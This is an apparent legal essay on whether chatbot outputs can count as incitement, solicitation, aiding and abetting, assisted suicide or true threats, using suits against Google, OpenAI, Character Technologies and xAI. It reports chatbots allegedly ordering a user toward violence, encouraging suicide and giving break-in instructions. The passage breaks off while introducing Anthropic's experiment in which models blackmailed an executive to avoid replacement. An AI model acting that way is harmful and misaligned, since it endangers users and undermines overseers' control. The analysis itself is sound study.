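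Google relies on the line of cases that includes *McCollum*. It argues that product liability claims over ideas and their effect on listeners have consistently failed, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Its later brief denies that a plaintiff can base a tort claim on a "hazard" in words and ideas, or on editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse to respond (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026). The family answers that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). If the judge agrees with the family, the media cases won't apply. If she doesn't, the family will need another argument for avoiding them, and *Weirum* offers the most promising one in California.

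In *Weirum*, people at the station planned the contest, wrote the announcements and could foresee that young drivers would race, whereas nobody at Google wrote the mission to the storage center. This difference makes the comparison imperfect, but it matters less for negligence than for incitement. The station's managers had not wanted a crash either, and the court held them responsible because they should have seen the danger.

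The fear of self-censorship in *Olivia N.* is harder to dismiss. Volokh, who filed a brief supporting Character Technologies, told McHugh that restrictions would interfere with people who have legitimate uses for the technology. How much they would interfere depends on what the law demands. NBC could not have protected the girl on the beach without cutting the scene for every viewer. A chatbot company can, at least in principle, stop its model from sending a particular man to attack a truck while still letting it write thrillers about men who attack trucks. A duty limited to personal instructions to commit violence would therefore cost readers much less than the duty that the court rejected in *Olivia N.*

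A judge who nevertheless followed *McCollum* would require incitement and have to apply each of its elements to the messages.

### Whether the wording is directed to an act

The alleged messages to Gavalas are extremely direct. They are commands that specify a target, a place, when to begin, and the result, which is a destroyed truck and no surviving witnesses. They were also addressed to one man who had been asking for orders, whereas Hess spoke to nobody in particular.

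The chatbot's wording was much weaker in the Texas suit against Character Technologies. Two families sued the company in December 2024, one of them over its chatbots' conversations with a teenage boy who had autism. When he complained to a chatbot that his parents had limited his phone use, it replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read news such as "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse." It said that such stories helped it understand a little why this happens, and that it had no hope for his parents. The family alleged that the boy had become violent at home, but he did not kill anyone. McHugh reports that Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits over users' mental health crises.

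That remark is horrible, but it expresses sympathy for people who kill their parents without telling the boy to do anything. *Brandenburg* protects someone who teaches that violence is justified, and expressing sympathy for violent people is milder than that. The parents' lawyers could reply that a hint can move a lonely boy as effectively as an order, especially when it follows his complaint about his parents. That's true, but a court that treated every such hint as incitement would have to treat a friend the same way if she said, after a bad divorce, that she can see why people poison their husbands. The remark better supports an argument that the design was careless than an argument that the output was incitement, and by a wide margin.

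Even an explicit order doesn't settle the matter, because context can change its meaning. "Destroy the truck and leave no witnesses" would be harmless in what both sides understood to be a game, so Google's description of the exchanges as role-playing matters. If Gavalas had set up a spy story and enjoyed it as one, the messages would have been part of the fiction, much as the draftee's remark about President Johnson in *Watts* was hyperbole to the people who laughed at it. The family's best answer is that when he asked whether this was role-play, Gemini allegedly treated the question as a symptom. His drive to Miami with knives also suggests that he no longer took it as a story. Google would point to the times Gemini told him it was an AI, and a court would need the full transcript to know when those reminders came and whether Gemini later contradicted them.

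Wording can thus show that a message calls for an act. *Hess* also seems to require that someone wanted the act, which wording alone can't show. An order from a person is usually good evidence that he wants someone to carry it out, but the same words from a model are much weaker evidence of what anyone wanted. The family alleges that Google designed Gemini never to break character and to maximize engagement through emotional dependency. If they prove it, that would show that the company wanted Gavalas to keep talking, but not that it wanted him to attack a truck.

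A court could divide the element into two steps. It would first ask whether a reasonable person in the user's position would read the message, in context, as a call to commit a crime, and then look separately for the mental state. If the allegations are accurate, the Gavalas messages would probably pass the first step. The Texas remark would fail it, so the court could stop without considering mental state.

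### What is imminent after weeks of conversation

A speech at a rally has an obvious starting point for measuring how soon violence is to follow, but a private conversation can run for weeks, moving from flattery to talk of enemies to an order. If the court measures from the first message, the violence looks remote, and if it considers only the last, it may ignore the earlier messages that gave the order its force.

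For the events of September 29, the starting point would hardly matter, because the order named that day's mission, the drive took about an hour and a half, and Gemini allegedly repeated the instruction when he arrived. Even a judge who reads "imminent" strictly could find that these facts meet the requirement. The facts also closely resemble *Weirum*, because a chatbot on a phone travels with its user. Unlike a pamphlet, it can tell him that he has reached the right address and turn an instruction to act someday into one to act now.

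The messages that led up to the order are harder to classify as incitement. Telling someone that the government is hunting him, or that his father is a spy, does not call for any particular crime at any particular time. Under the usual reading of *Brandenburg*, these messages are not incitement even if they made him more willing to obey the order.

Green (2019), in *Digitizing Brandenburg*, argues that courts should judge imminence by causation, or what Green calls the "ready-to-take-place-ness" of the crime. Courts usually judge it by closeness in time and space. The Latin root of "imminent" suggests something overhanging, such as a rock that is bound to fall although nobody knows when. Under Green's test, a judge would examine the causal chain between the words and the violence, and a crime could be imminent even if it happened far away and much later. Green was writing about the internet,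 where people can read words long after they were written.

Green argues that courts are already moving in this direction without fully acknowledging it. A Montana judge wrote in 1995 that immediacy "cannot be the entire test" and that imminent harm means a highly predictable result. In a 1979 California case, a man had offered a reward to anyone who killed or seriously injured an American Nazi at an event five weeks away, and the court found imminence. Green acknowledges that politics could explain some of these cases just as well, since courts have often protected white supremacists more than their opponents.

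The causal reading is attractive for long conversations. Gavalas's actual mission on September 29 lacked only a truck. If weeks of messages had brought him to the point of carrying out whatever mission came next, the violence could have been ready to take place before Gemini named a date.

But it is not clear how a judge should count the links. Gavalas could have closed the app after every message, so a conversation of a thousand messages might contain a thousand decisions. It might instead be a single continuous influence if he had lost the ability to question it. Under the Montana judge's version, a court avoids the counting by asking whether the result was highly predictable. That makes imminence hard to distinguish from likelihood, which *Brandenburg* already requires separately, so the three-element test would in practice have two elements.

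Measuring time, unlike measuring predictability, also shows whether opponents have a chance to respond. In a separate opinion in the 1927 California case that *Brandenburg* later overruled, Justice Brandeis argued that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence." A newspaper that calls for a riot next month gives its opponents a month in which they may persuade readers not to take part, so the government has no need to silence the paper.

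That reasoning works badly for a private chat. Nobody could answer Gemini's claims about the storage center because nobody but Jonathan heard them. Only his father might have noticed, and Gemini had allegedly told Jonathan not to trust him. Weeks passed with little opportunity for the discussion Brandeis had in mind. Private letters raise the same difficulty. This supports allowing a somewhat longer interval in private conversations than at rallies, but not an unlimited one, since a person who stops talking to a chatbot for a few days may well talk to someone else.

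The most workable rule would measure imminence from the last message urging the crime to the time the listener was told to act. Earlier messages would be evidence of how he understood the order and how likely he was to obey it. Under that rule, the September 29 instruction meets the imminence requirement, and a deployer can't avoid that result by pointing out that the conversation began in August. The earlier talk of federal agents is not incitement by itself. The Texas remark fails again because it named no act for the boy to commit, so a judge would have no time of action to measure to.

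### Likely for whom

According to Futurism, the family argues that the missing truck may have been the only thing that kept Gavalas from hurting or killing someone. Google could respond that the attack was never likely, because Gemini had invented the robot and no truck was bringing it. But the storage center was a real place near a cargo hub, where an ordinary truck and driver might have pulled in. A court should judge likelihood by the circumstances when Gavalas received the order, not by whether a truck happened to arrive later. By the time he received it, he had reportedly armed himself and driven across South Florida on the chatbot's instructions.

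His journey is good evidence about him, though it doesn't prove he would have used the knives. It is very weak evidence about anyone else. Most people who received the same messages would have laughed, reported them or closed the app. Whether the violence was "likely" therefore depends on whether the court considers this listener, an average listener or everyone who receives such messages.

Some invented figures show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 clear urgings of violence a day, each to a different user, and one recipient in 10,000 would act on one. Any given message is then very unlikely to cause harm. But the expected number of violent acts per day is

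1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

or about one every ten days. If the users act independently, the chance of at least one act after *n* messages is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Period | Messages | Expected acts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| One day | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Ten days | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Thirty days | 30,000 | 3 | 95% |

After about a week, somebody has more likely than not acted. A plaintiff could argue that violence was therefore likely, and point out that courts already add up the risk across an audience. When an agitator addresses 1,000 people, it is enough that at least one of them would probably turn violent, even if no particular listener was likely to.

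Speech to a crowd is a weaker precedent than it seems. With the same figures, a speech to 1,000 people would have a 9.5 percent chance of provoking at least one of them to act, which few judges would call likely. Real crowds are more dangerous than this because their members embolden each other, which the judges in *Herceg* saw as the concern behind incitement law. Chatbot users sit alone, and one user's decision doesn't usually embolden the next. A speaker at a rally also gives one speech to everyone, whereas the 1,000 messages are separate replies in separate conversations.

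Adding up the messages also makes imminence harder to show, because the total reaches a high probability only over a week or more, while imminence requires the crime to follow soon after the words. *Brandenburg* asks whether the advocacy at issue is likely to produce imminent lawless action, so likelihood and imminence should concern the same words. A plaintiff who argued that each act would quickly follow its own message, and that such an act was almost certain over the month, would be using a single message to show imminence but all 30,000 to show likelihood.

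An average listener is no better as a guide. That standard made sense in *McCollum*, where Osbourne had released the same record to everyone and the court could ask how a rational person would take it. A reply composed for one user has no average listener. The figure of one in 10,000 can also hide very different situations. Perhaps every recipient has the same tiny chance of acting. Or perhaps one recipient in 5,000 is as likely as not to act and the rest never would:

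1/5,000 × 1/2 = 1/10,000

The average is the same, and so is the rate of about one act every ten days. But in the second situation, about once every five days, the chatbot urges someone to commit violence, and that person has an even chance of doing so. Only those messages satisfy the likelihood element or come close, depending on how a court defines "likely."

Courts should judge how likely the output was to lead the person who actually received it to commit violence. This is less speculative for a chatbot than for a record or a film, because the conversation often contains the evidence. It may show that the user has a weapon, is near the target or has obeyed earlier instructions. To be fair to defendants, a court should consider only evidence that was available before the violence. Otherwise, every user who acted would seem in hindsight to have been likely to act, and a company could be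 liable for a susceptibility that the conversation never revealed.

This approach leaves the total number of urgings out of the incitement test, though a jury deciding whether a company took reasonable care should hear about it. It also makes the records of individual accounts important. The complaint alleges that between August and early October Google's moderation system attached 38 "sensitive query" flags to Gavalas's account, for signs of self-harm, violence or illegal activity, and that no person ever reviewed the exchanges, according to IBTimes UK. Edelson was more cautious in an interview with O'Brien, saying it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations had reached human reviewers. If the flags existed, they could help show that this listener was dangerous to send on a mission, but not that anyone at Google knew it, unless someone had looked.

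## Separating urging an act from helping with it

Gemini allegedly ordered Jonathan Gavalas to attack a truck. Most suits over violence instead allege that a chatbot answered questions. After the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about times, places, guns and ammunition (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Telling someone when a student union is crowded doesn't urge him to do anything, so a court applying *Brandenburg* would find the first element unmet.

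The imminence requirement also fits assistance badly. People who plan a crime look things up early, so the more carefully someone prepares, the longer the gap between the help and the violence. The laws against aiding or soliciting a crime don't require the crime to follow at once, but they do require intent.

### Solicitation and aiding and abetting

Helaman Hansen falsely told noncitizens that they could become U.S. citizens through adult adoption. More than 450 people joined his program, and he took in nearly $2 million. A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing illegal immigration, among other crimes. He argued that the law was invalid because it would also punish an op-ed defending the right of undocumented people to stay.

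In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by reading the law narrowly. They held that "encourage" and "induce" in it refer to two old forms of criminal liability, solicitation and facilitation. Solicitation means intentionally encouraging an unlawful act. Facilitation, or aiding and abetting, means helping a wrongdoer with the intent to further the offense. Words alone can be enough for either, and the First Amendment does not protect such words because the Court treats them as part of the crime.

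| | Incitement | Solicitation | Aiding and abetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the words do | Advocate lawbreaking | Encourage a particular unlawful act | Help someone commit an offense |
| Mental state | Intent, presumably purpose or knowledge | Intent to bring about that act | Intent to further that offense |
| Timing | The crime must be imminent | No requirement | No requirement |
| Must the crime happen? | No, but it must be likely | No | Yes |

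Speech that falls short of incitement may still be solicitation. Someone who tells a friend to burn down a warehouse next month is not inciting him, because next month isn't imminent, but she may be soliciting arson. If prosecutors can always charge solicitation instead, *Brandenburg* protects very little. Hajdin (2026), in *Freedom of Speech and Criminal Solicitation*, argues that *Hansen* left this problem unexplained. He would limit solicitation to direct, intentional encouragement of a specific unlawful act that is likely to cause harm, and keep *Brandenburg* for advocacy with more than minimal constitutional value. A call to block a particular road in protest would presumably stay under *Brandenburg*.

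Others would draw the line elsewhere. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues that solicitation must be highly specific, a concern that goes back at least to an 1874 treatise. An American Constitution Society (2025) analysis would require more than encouragement, such as help or an offer to hire someone. Rook's instruction to go next door tonight and hurt the neighbor would probably be specific enough for Hajdin, but Rook didn't offer anything. Under all of these approaches, a prosecutor still has to find a person who intended the attack.

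Intent is an even bigger obstacle to liability when a chatbot has only supplied facts. A clerk who sells a crowbar to a burglar isn't an accomplice unless he means to help with the burglary. Civil law can require less. In *Rice v. Paladin*, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited Judge Learned Hand's view that civil liability requires only that the crime be a "natural consequence" of the helper's act. But the court thought the First Amendment might require more when the help consists of words.

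### *Rice v. Paladin* without the concession

In 1993 James Perry murdered three people, including the ex-wife and disabled son of the man who had hired him. He had prepared using *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued the manual's publisher for aiding and abetting the murders, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) recount in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*.

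For the purposes of its motion, Paladin conceded that it had assisted Perry and that it "intended and had knowledge" that criminals would use its books to plan murder for hire, but it argued that the First Amendment still protected the manual. The trial judge agreed, treating the case as one about incitement. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he noted that Perry had killed a year after buying the book and that nothing in it commanded anyone to kill immediately.

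The Fourth Circuit reversed in 1997. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, but that *Hit Man* gave instructions so detailed that they were comparable to helping the killer in person. Paladin, the publisher, settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* reports that the appeals court thought Paladin's "astonishing" stipulations about its intent made the case unique. Few companies will admit to intending murder. But the court also said that a jury could have found intent without the stipulations. The manual described itself as an instruction book on murder, and its text repeatedly reassured readers who might have second thoughts. Paladin had advertised it to people who wanted to commit crimes, and the judges could not think of a believable lawful use for it. They thought this evidence was enough taken together,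 though each piece might not have been enough alone.

None of this applies to a general chatbot. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for homework, office work and almost everything else, and nearly all of its uses are lawful. A developer would be in Paladin's position if it built a chatbot for aspiring killers, advertised it to them and trained it to calm their nerves. *Rice* would be a strong precedent against that developer even if its lawyers conceded nothing.

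Against any other defendant, *Rice* may help the defense more than the plaintiff. The judges wrote that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. They also distinguished copycat crimes, because a broadcaster presumably never intends viewers to imitate the violence it shows. A developer could likewise argue that it never intends users to imitate violence described in its model's answers.

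Plaintiffs can cite one good passage, in which the court compared selling *Hit Man* to the public with handing it to a particular person whom the publisher knew to be interested in murder. The court noted that even Paladin had effectively conceded it could be liable in the second case. A chatbot also gives its answers to a particular person, who may have revealed his plans. But the publisher in the comparison knows of its customer's interest in murder, while a company whose employees haven't read the conversation doesn't know what the user revealed.

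*Rice* doesn't bind courts in Florida or California, and the Supreme Court has never settled the issue. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Incitement to Imminent Lawless Action*, Justice Stevens said in 2002 that the Court had not yet decided how far the Constitution protects "instructional speech."

### Careless instructions and *Winter*

Families who can't prove intent usually sue for negligence or a defective product, and developers respond by citing *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit case about a mushroom encyclopedia. The poisoned readers had sued for negligence and also argued that the book was a defective product, which could make the seller liable even if it had been careful. The court held that only the paper and print could be a product, not the ideas, and worried that liability would deter authors. It refused to make an exception for manuals on dangerous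 activities because it saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live.

Together, *Winter* and *Rice* suggest that a publisher is liable for instructions it meant criminals to use, but not for instructions that merely led to harm. A company whose chatbot gave true answers to a future murderer would seem not to be liable.

The comparison with *Winter* is imperfect because Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia, but bought finished copies from a British publisher, whereas a developer's own system composes the answer. The court also accepted that aeronautical charts are products, because they are technical tools like a compass, and suggested that software might be one too if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. ChatGPT is software, but it is hard to say what result it failed to produce when it correctly identified a gun. A plaintiff would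 do better to argue that a safety feature malfunctioned by failing to detect a dangerous user, since that argument doesn't depend on calling an idea defective.

### *Joshi v. OpenAI*

On April 17, 2025, Phoenix Ikner, a student, killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026.

Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), describes hundreds of chats over several months. Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT about homework and dating, told it he was lonely and depressed, and discussed Nazis and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photos of his stepmother's guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked. He asked what makes a shooting national news and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at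 his university, and then what would happen to the shooter.

Joshi alleges that these discussions amounted to "co-conspiring," which OpenAI has denied, according to Claims Journal (2026). A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and nothing in the quoted answers resembles such an agreement. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions and helped convince him that violence can be necessary. Those allegations are closer to incitement, but the answers the complaint quotes at length are factual.

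Joshi's better theory is that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots." She says any thinking person who had read all the chats would have concluded that Ikner was about to hurt people. She lists things OpenAI could have built, such as software that estimates a user's intent and a process for sending worrying conversations to human reviewers. This is the malfunction argument that *Winter* leaves open, and it doesn't require proof that OpenAI wanted to help a murderer.

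OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged anything harmful. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) develops this objection in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*. People ask how a gun works because they hunt, and they research mass shootings to write about or prevent them. A student who asks what would follow a shooting on campus may be afraid of one. Ikner may also have spread his questions over separate sessions, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT had access to the earlier ones when it answered the later ones.

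Brown is right about nearly every question taken alone, and the complaint describes no message in which Ikner announces a plan. Her point about memory is weaker. Joshi alleges that days before the shooting, ChatGPT recalled Ikner's earlier remark that he had become a Christian. If it could recall that, a jury might ask why it never connected the photos of guns with the questions about a shooting at his own university.

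The public availability of the information bears mainly on causation, meaning whether the attack would have happened anyway. The complaint alleges that Ikner relied on ChatGPT's instructions for a shotgun, which is awkward for the causation argument because the shotgun didn't fire and he went back to his car for a handgun. But ChatGPT had explained the handgun too, and he attacked during the hours it had described as busy, though a student could have guessed that a student union is busy around lunchtime.

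Brown also warns that companies facing liability would report anyone who asks about guns or mental health, and that the police would drown in useless reports. Some invented numbers support part of this. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning a shooting. A detector catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000:

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000

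Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is dangerous, so reporting every flagged user to the police would seriously harm many innocent people. A large company could afford to have trained employees read the conversations first, although this would intrude on users' privacy. The rarity of dangerous users is therefore a much stronger objection to a duty to report flagged users than to a duty to review their conversations.

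In September 2026 OpenAI moved to dismiss. The first argument Law360 describes is that the company could not have known what Ikner planned. That doesn't follow just from nobody having read the chats, because what a careful company would have discovered also matters in negligence law. The lack of a duty to warn is a better defense, because American law ordinarily doesn't require people to warn strangers about someone else's crime.

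Joshi tries to derive the duty from OpenAI's founding mission to benefit "all of humanity," which she regards as a voluntary promise to protect the public. Companies can take on duties voluntarily. In *Winter*, the court cited a case in which the magazine *Good Housekeeping* was liable for a defective product because it had examined the product and given it a seal of approval. This part of Joshi's argument is weak because a mission statement is much vaguer than a seal on a particular item.

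Her October reply to OpenAI's free-speech defense, also covered by Law360, is the latest reported step in the case. If the judge treats ChatGPT's answers as speech, the warning in *Rice* about mere foreseeability could count against her. Her argument would be stronger if she attacked the lack of human review, since OpenAI could have reviewed the chats without changing any answer. Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

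Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. After reviewing the chat logs, he declared that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder." That is doubtful on the facts in Joshi's complaint. A person who had answered the same questions would be an accomplice only if he meant to help with the killing, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that from correct answers about guns and lunch hours. Since ChatGPT isn't a person, Uthmeier would also have to find that intent within OpenAI, where nobody is known to have read the chats before the attack.

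His separate civil suit, filed in June 2026, avoids that problem because Florida can win on deception without showing that anyone meant to help Ikner. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while hiding its risks. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the office also alleges that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, and that OpenAI faces more than 20 suits, including some over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

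### When the act is suicide

Suicide is generally not a crime, so it hardly counts as "lawless action," and a state that wants to punish someone for his part in another person's suicide needs a basis other than incitement. The highest courts of Minnesota and Massachusetts have each found a different one.

William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, looked for suicidal people online and urged two of them, Mark Drybrough and Nadia Kajouji, to kill themselves. Both died. Verdict's *Minnesota Court Rules First Amendment Protects Encouraging Suicide* (2014) explains that a Minnesota law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide, with up to 15 years in prison. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could prosecute him for assisting but not for advising or encouraging. The trial judge had never decided whether he had assisted, so the court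 sent the case back. He was later convicted of assisting Drybrough's suicide.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Helping Someone Kill Himself Is Illegal* (2014), the court thought the ban on encouraging suicide was too broad because it would criminalize general discussion of the subject. The ban on assisting was narrower because assisting meant enabling a particular person to act, which the majority thought someone could do through speech alone. A dissenting justice would not have applied even that ban to a person who had only spoken, and on that view a chatbot's text could never count as assistance. Under the majority's rule, dry instructions can be criminal while a cruel plea to die is protected, although many people would find the plea worse.

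Massachusetts reached nearly the opposite result in *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself in 2014. She had sent him many messages urging him to do it. When he stopped partway and said he was afraid, she told him to go on. The state had no statute on encouraging or assisting suicide, so prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter, which requires wanton or reckless conduct. The trial judge convicted her for that final instruction because he thought Roy had broken the link between her earlier messages and his death when he stopped.

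Massachusetts's highest court affirmed Carter's conviction in 2019. It rejected her free-speech defense because it had applied the law only to pressure that overpowers a vulnerable person's will to live. Discussing suicide, or supporting a dying relative who is considering it, remained lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. Minnesota's court rejected a ban on all encouragement, while Massachusetts punished one person for coercing another at a decisive moment, so the two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Still, Carter's conviction shows that encouragement alone can lead to prison.

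*Raine v. OpenAI* involves both kinds of speech. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, offered to help write a note, described his wish to die in sympathetic terms and discouraged him from letting his family see what he intended. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he violated its terms of use.

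Under Minnesota's approach, the allegations about the information and the offer of a note are dangerous for a defendant because both could have enabled a particular person to act. The sympathetic remarks would probably be protected. Under the Massachusetts approach, the sympathy and secrecy matter more, and a court would look closely at the final conversation for something like Carter's instruction to go on. California's own statute, which the Raines invoke, forbids deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide. Minnesota's court struck down that state's bans on advising and encouraging.

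Both prosecutions also depended on the defendant knowing whom he or she was talking to. Carter could be reckless because Roy had told her he was afraid, and Melchert-Dinkel had sought out his victims. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but like the flags on Gavalas's account, these don't prove that a person at the company knew about the messages. The family's product liability and negligence claims don't require that proof, so they are more promising than an accusation of deliberate encouragement.

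The objection that the answers were neutral information is much weaker in *Raine* than in *Joshi*. Ikner's questions could have come from a hunter, a reporter or a nervous student, but Adam's parents say he had told ChatGPT that he wanted to die. Similarly, a pharmacist's explanation of a drug's dangers stops being neutral information once the customer has said he wants to die.

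## Testing an output for a true threat

Incitement, solicitation and assistance all concern a crime that someone else may commit. A threat states what the speaker will do, so it frightens the recipient only if she believes there is someone who could do it. The harm also comes sooner: a woman who finds "I'll be waiting outside your office" in her inbox is afraid as soon as she reads it. If a program wrote the message and she doesn't know that, she is just as afraid.

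After *Elonis*, whether words are a threat depends on what they convey to the recipient, so a court can classify a model's output without examining the mental state of whoever or whatever produced it. But the output must convey that a speaker means to commit violence, which a joke doesn't. The U.S. Supreme Court's example in *Counterman* is "I am going to kill you for showing up late," which doesn't alarm the listener because they know the speaker. A recipient's knowledge of chatbots can make words harmless in the same way. A judge should therefore ask what a reasonable person with the recipient's knowledge of the source would expect to happen before asking whether anyone was reckless.

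### Grok's posts about Will Stancil

When someone on X asks Grok, xAI's chatbot, a question, the answer appears publicly under Grok's own account. On July 8, 2025, Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer who often argues about politics on the site, found posts from that account describing violence against him. According to *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025), a user called @kinocopter had asked Grok how to break into Stancil's house. Grok's answer listed what to bring and used the times of Stancil's posts to estimate when he was probably asleep.

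Other users joined in. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that Stancil counted hundreds of posts, including descriptions of rape and an ax murder. Less than a month earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman in her home.

Instructions for breaking into a house are assistance, since they tell someone else how to commit a crime. Another post described Musk assaulting Stancil, but no reader would have concluded that Musk was going to do it. Morrow and Eadicicco report in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* that Grok also described itself raping Stancil. Those posts were the closest in form to a threat, yet they conveyed little danger, because Stancil dismissed Grok as a robot and wasn't afraid of it. He told The Minnesota Star Tribune that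 the people asking the questions unnerved him more.

A question can convey a threat. Someone who publicly asks how to get into a named man's home may well give that man the impression that the asker is thinking of going there, even if the question begins with "hypothetically." The user's best defense is that he was trolling and that everyone watching knew it, much as the listeners in *Watts* laughed at a young man's remark about the President. But Stancil was reading the posts, while the President was not at the rally in *Watts*. *Wheeler* is less useful to a prosecutor than it might seem, because the followers urged to attack police in that case seemed to be under the defendant's command, and nobody commanded the crowd around Stancil.

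The first user could say he hadn't known what Grok would write. According to the AI Incident Database, Stancil says Grok used to refuse such requests, and the answer went out before the user had read it. That reasonably excuses the contents of the first answer, but not the question. Users who read that answer and asked for another are the easiest in the case to call reckless, because they no longer had that excuse. Stancil had also posted a screenshot and written that it was time for a lawyer, so later users could see he wasn't treating the matter as a joke.

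xAI's position changed during the day. By the company's own account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 brought back old instructions. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another told it to be engaging. The company noticed bad replies the next morning and began investigating. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI knew that something was wrong.

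Nobody has shown that anyone at xAI saw a post about Stancil during the night, and knowing that a chatbot sometimes goes wrong is not the same as knowing about a particular message. The case against the company is better from the morning on, because the risk then came from a single public account rather than from one bad answer among millions of unrelated conversations, and xAI could remove it by switching off replies, as it eventually did. But the company mentioned only "undesired responses" in its statement, and much of the uproar that day was about Grok praising Hitler. A prosecutor would have to find an employee who knew that Grok was producing threats and left it running. Stancil invited lawyers to sue and "do some really fun discovery," so he seems to have understood how much depends on internal records.

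The Independent reported that Grok's responses were still online on Wednesday morning. Leaving them up looks bad for xAI, but the majority in *Counterman* described a reckless speaker as someone who knows how others may take his words and "delivers them anyway." Failing to delete a post isn't clearly the same as delivering it.

Stancil blames xAI's decision, two days before the posts, to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. He compares xAI to a roller coaster owner who removes the seat belts and can predict that someone will fall out. The comparison works well for negligence, but to show recklessness he would need evidence that someone at xAI actually foresaw answers like these, and permission to make politically incorrect claims is very different from permission to describe an ax murder. xAI blames different instructions, which it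 says the update unexpectedly restored.

Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts," which shifts some of the responsibility to users. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports that xAI has since sued a user for allegedly engineering prompts to get child sexual abuse material past Grok's safeguards. The same argument would be weak in Stancil's case, because on July 8 a user could get the output simply by asking for it.

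Readers saw the words on the Grok account, which makes xAI their publisher, but an account has no state of mind. Grok's explanations don't help establish one either. On the day the words appeared, it told Stancil that Musk's changes "dialed back the woke filters." When CNN later asked about Stancil, it answered that it had not threatened anyone and was now "a different iteration." A court should give these explanations no more weight than the confessions Starbuck got from Google's AI.

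### Gemini's message to a student

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini in 2024 for homework about the problems of aging adults when it produced a paragraph addressed to "You and only you." The paragraph called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended, "Please die. Please." He told CBS News that it scared him for more than a day (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). His sister, sitting next to him, wanted to throw her devices out the window. Google called the response "non-sensical" and said it had acted to prevent similar ones.

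Gemini's paragraph was clear English, so "non-sensical" is the wrong word. But it wasn't a threat, despite the headline, because it expressed a wish that Reddy would die without stating that Gemini or anyone else would act on it.

One of Counterman's messages to the singer was almost the same as Gemini's to Reddy: "You're not being good for human relations. Die." A jury could reasonably treat Counterman's message more seriously because he had kept writing after she blocked him and had asked whether she had been in a white Jeep. A woman who reads "Die" from a man who may be following her has reason to think that he might try to kill her. Reddy had no such reason to fear Gemini, since it had not been pursuing him and he could end the conversation by closing the window.

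The siblings also worried that the message might lead someone who was alone and already considering self-harm to act on it. That worry falls under the law on encouraging suicide, and Michelle Carter's case is only remotely comparable, because she knew the state of the boy she was pressuring. No one has identified a person who wanted Reddy to receive those words. Some Reddit users suspected that he had manipulated Gemini into producing them, which he denied. A court hearing a threats case wouldn't have to decide whether he did, because the words fail the true-threat test before mental state is considered.

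### Models that threatened an executive

Anthropic's blackmail experiment of June 2025 presents nearly the opposite problem, because the messages were unmistakable threats and the models had written down why they were sending them. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib 2025) describes how the researchers tested 16 models from several developers, each as an email agent at an imaginary company. In one version, the model had the harmless goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It could read the company's email and send its own.

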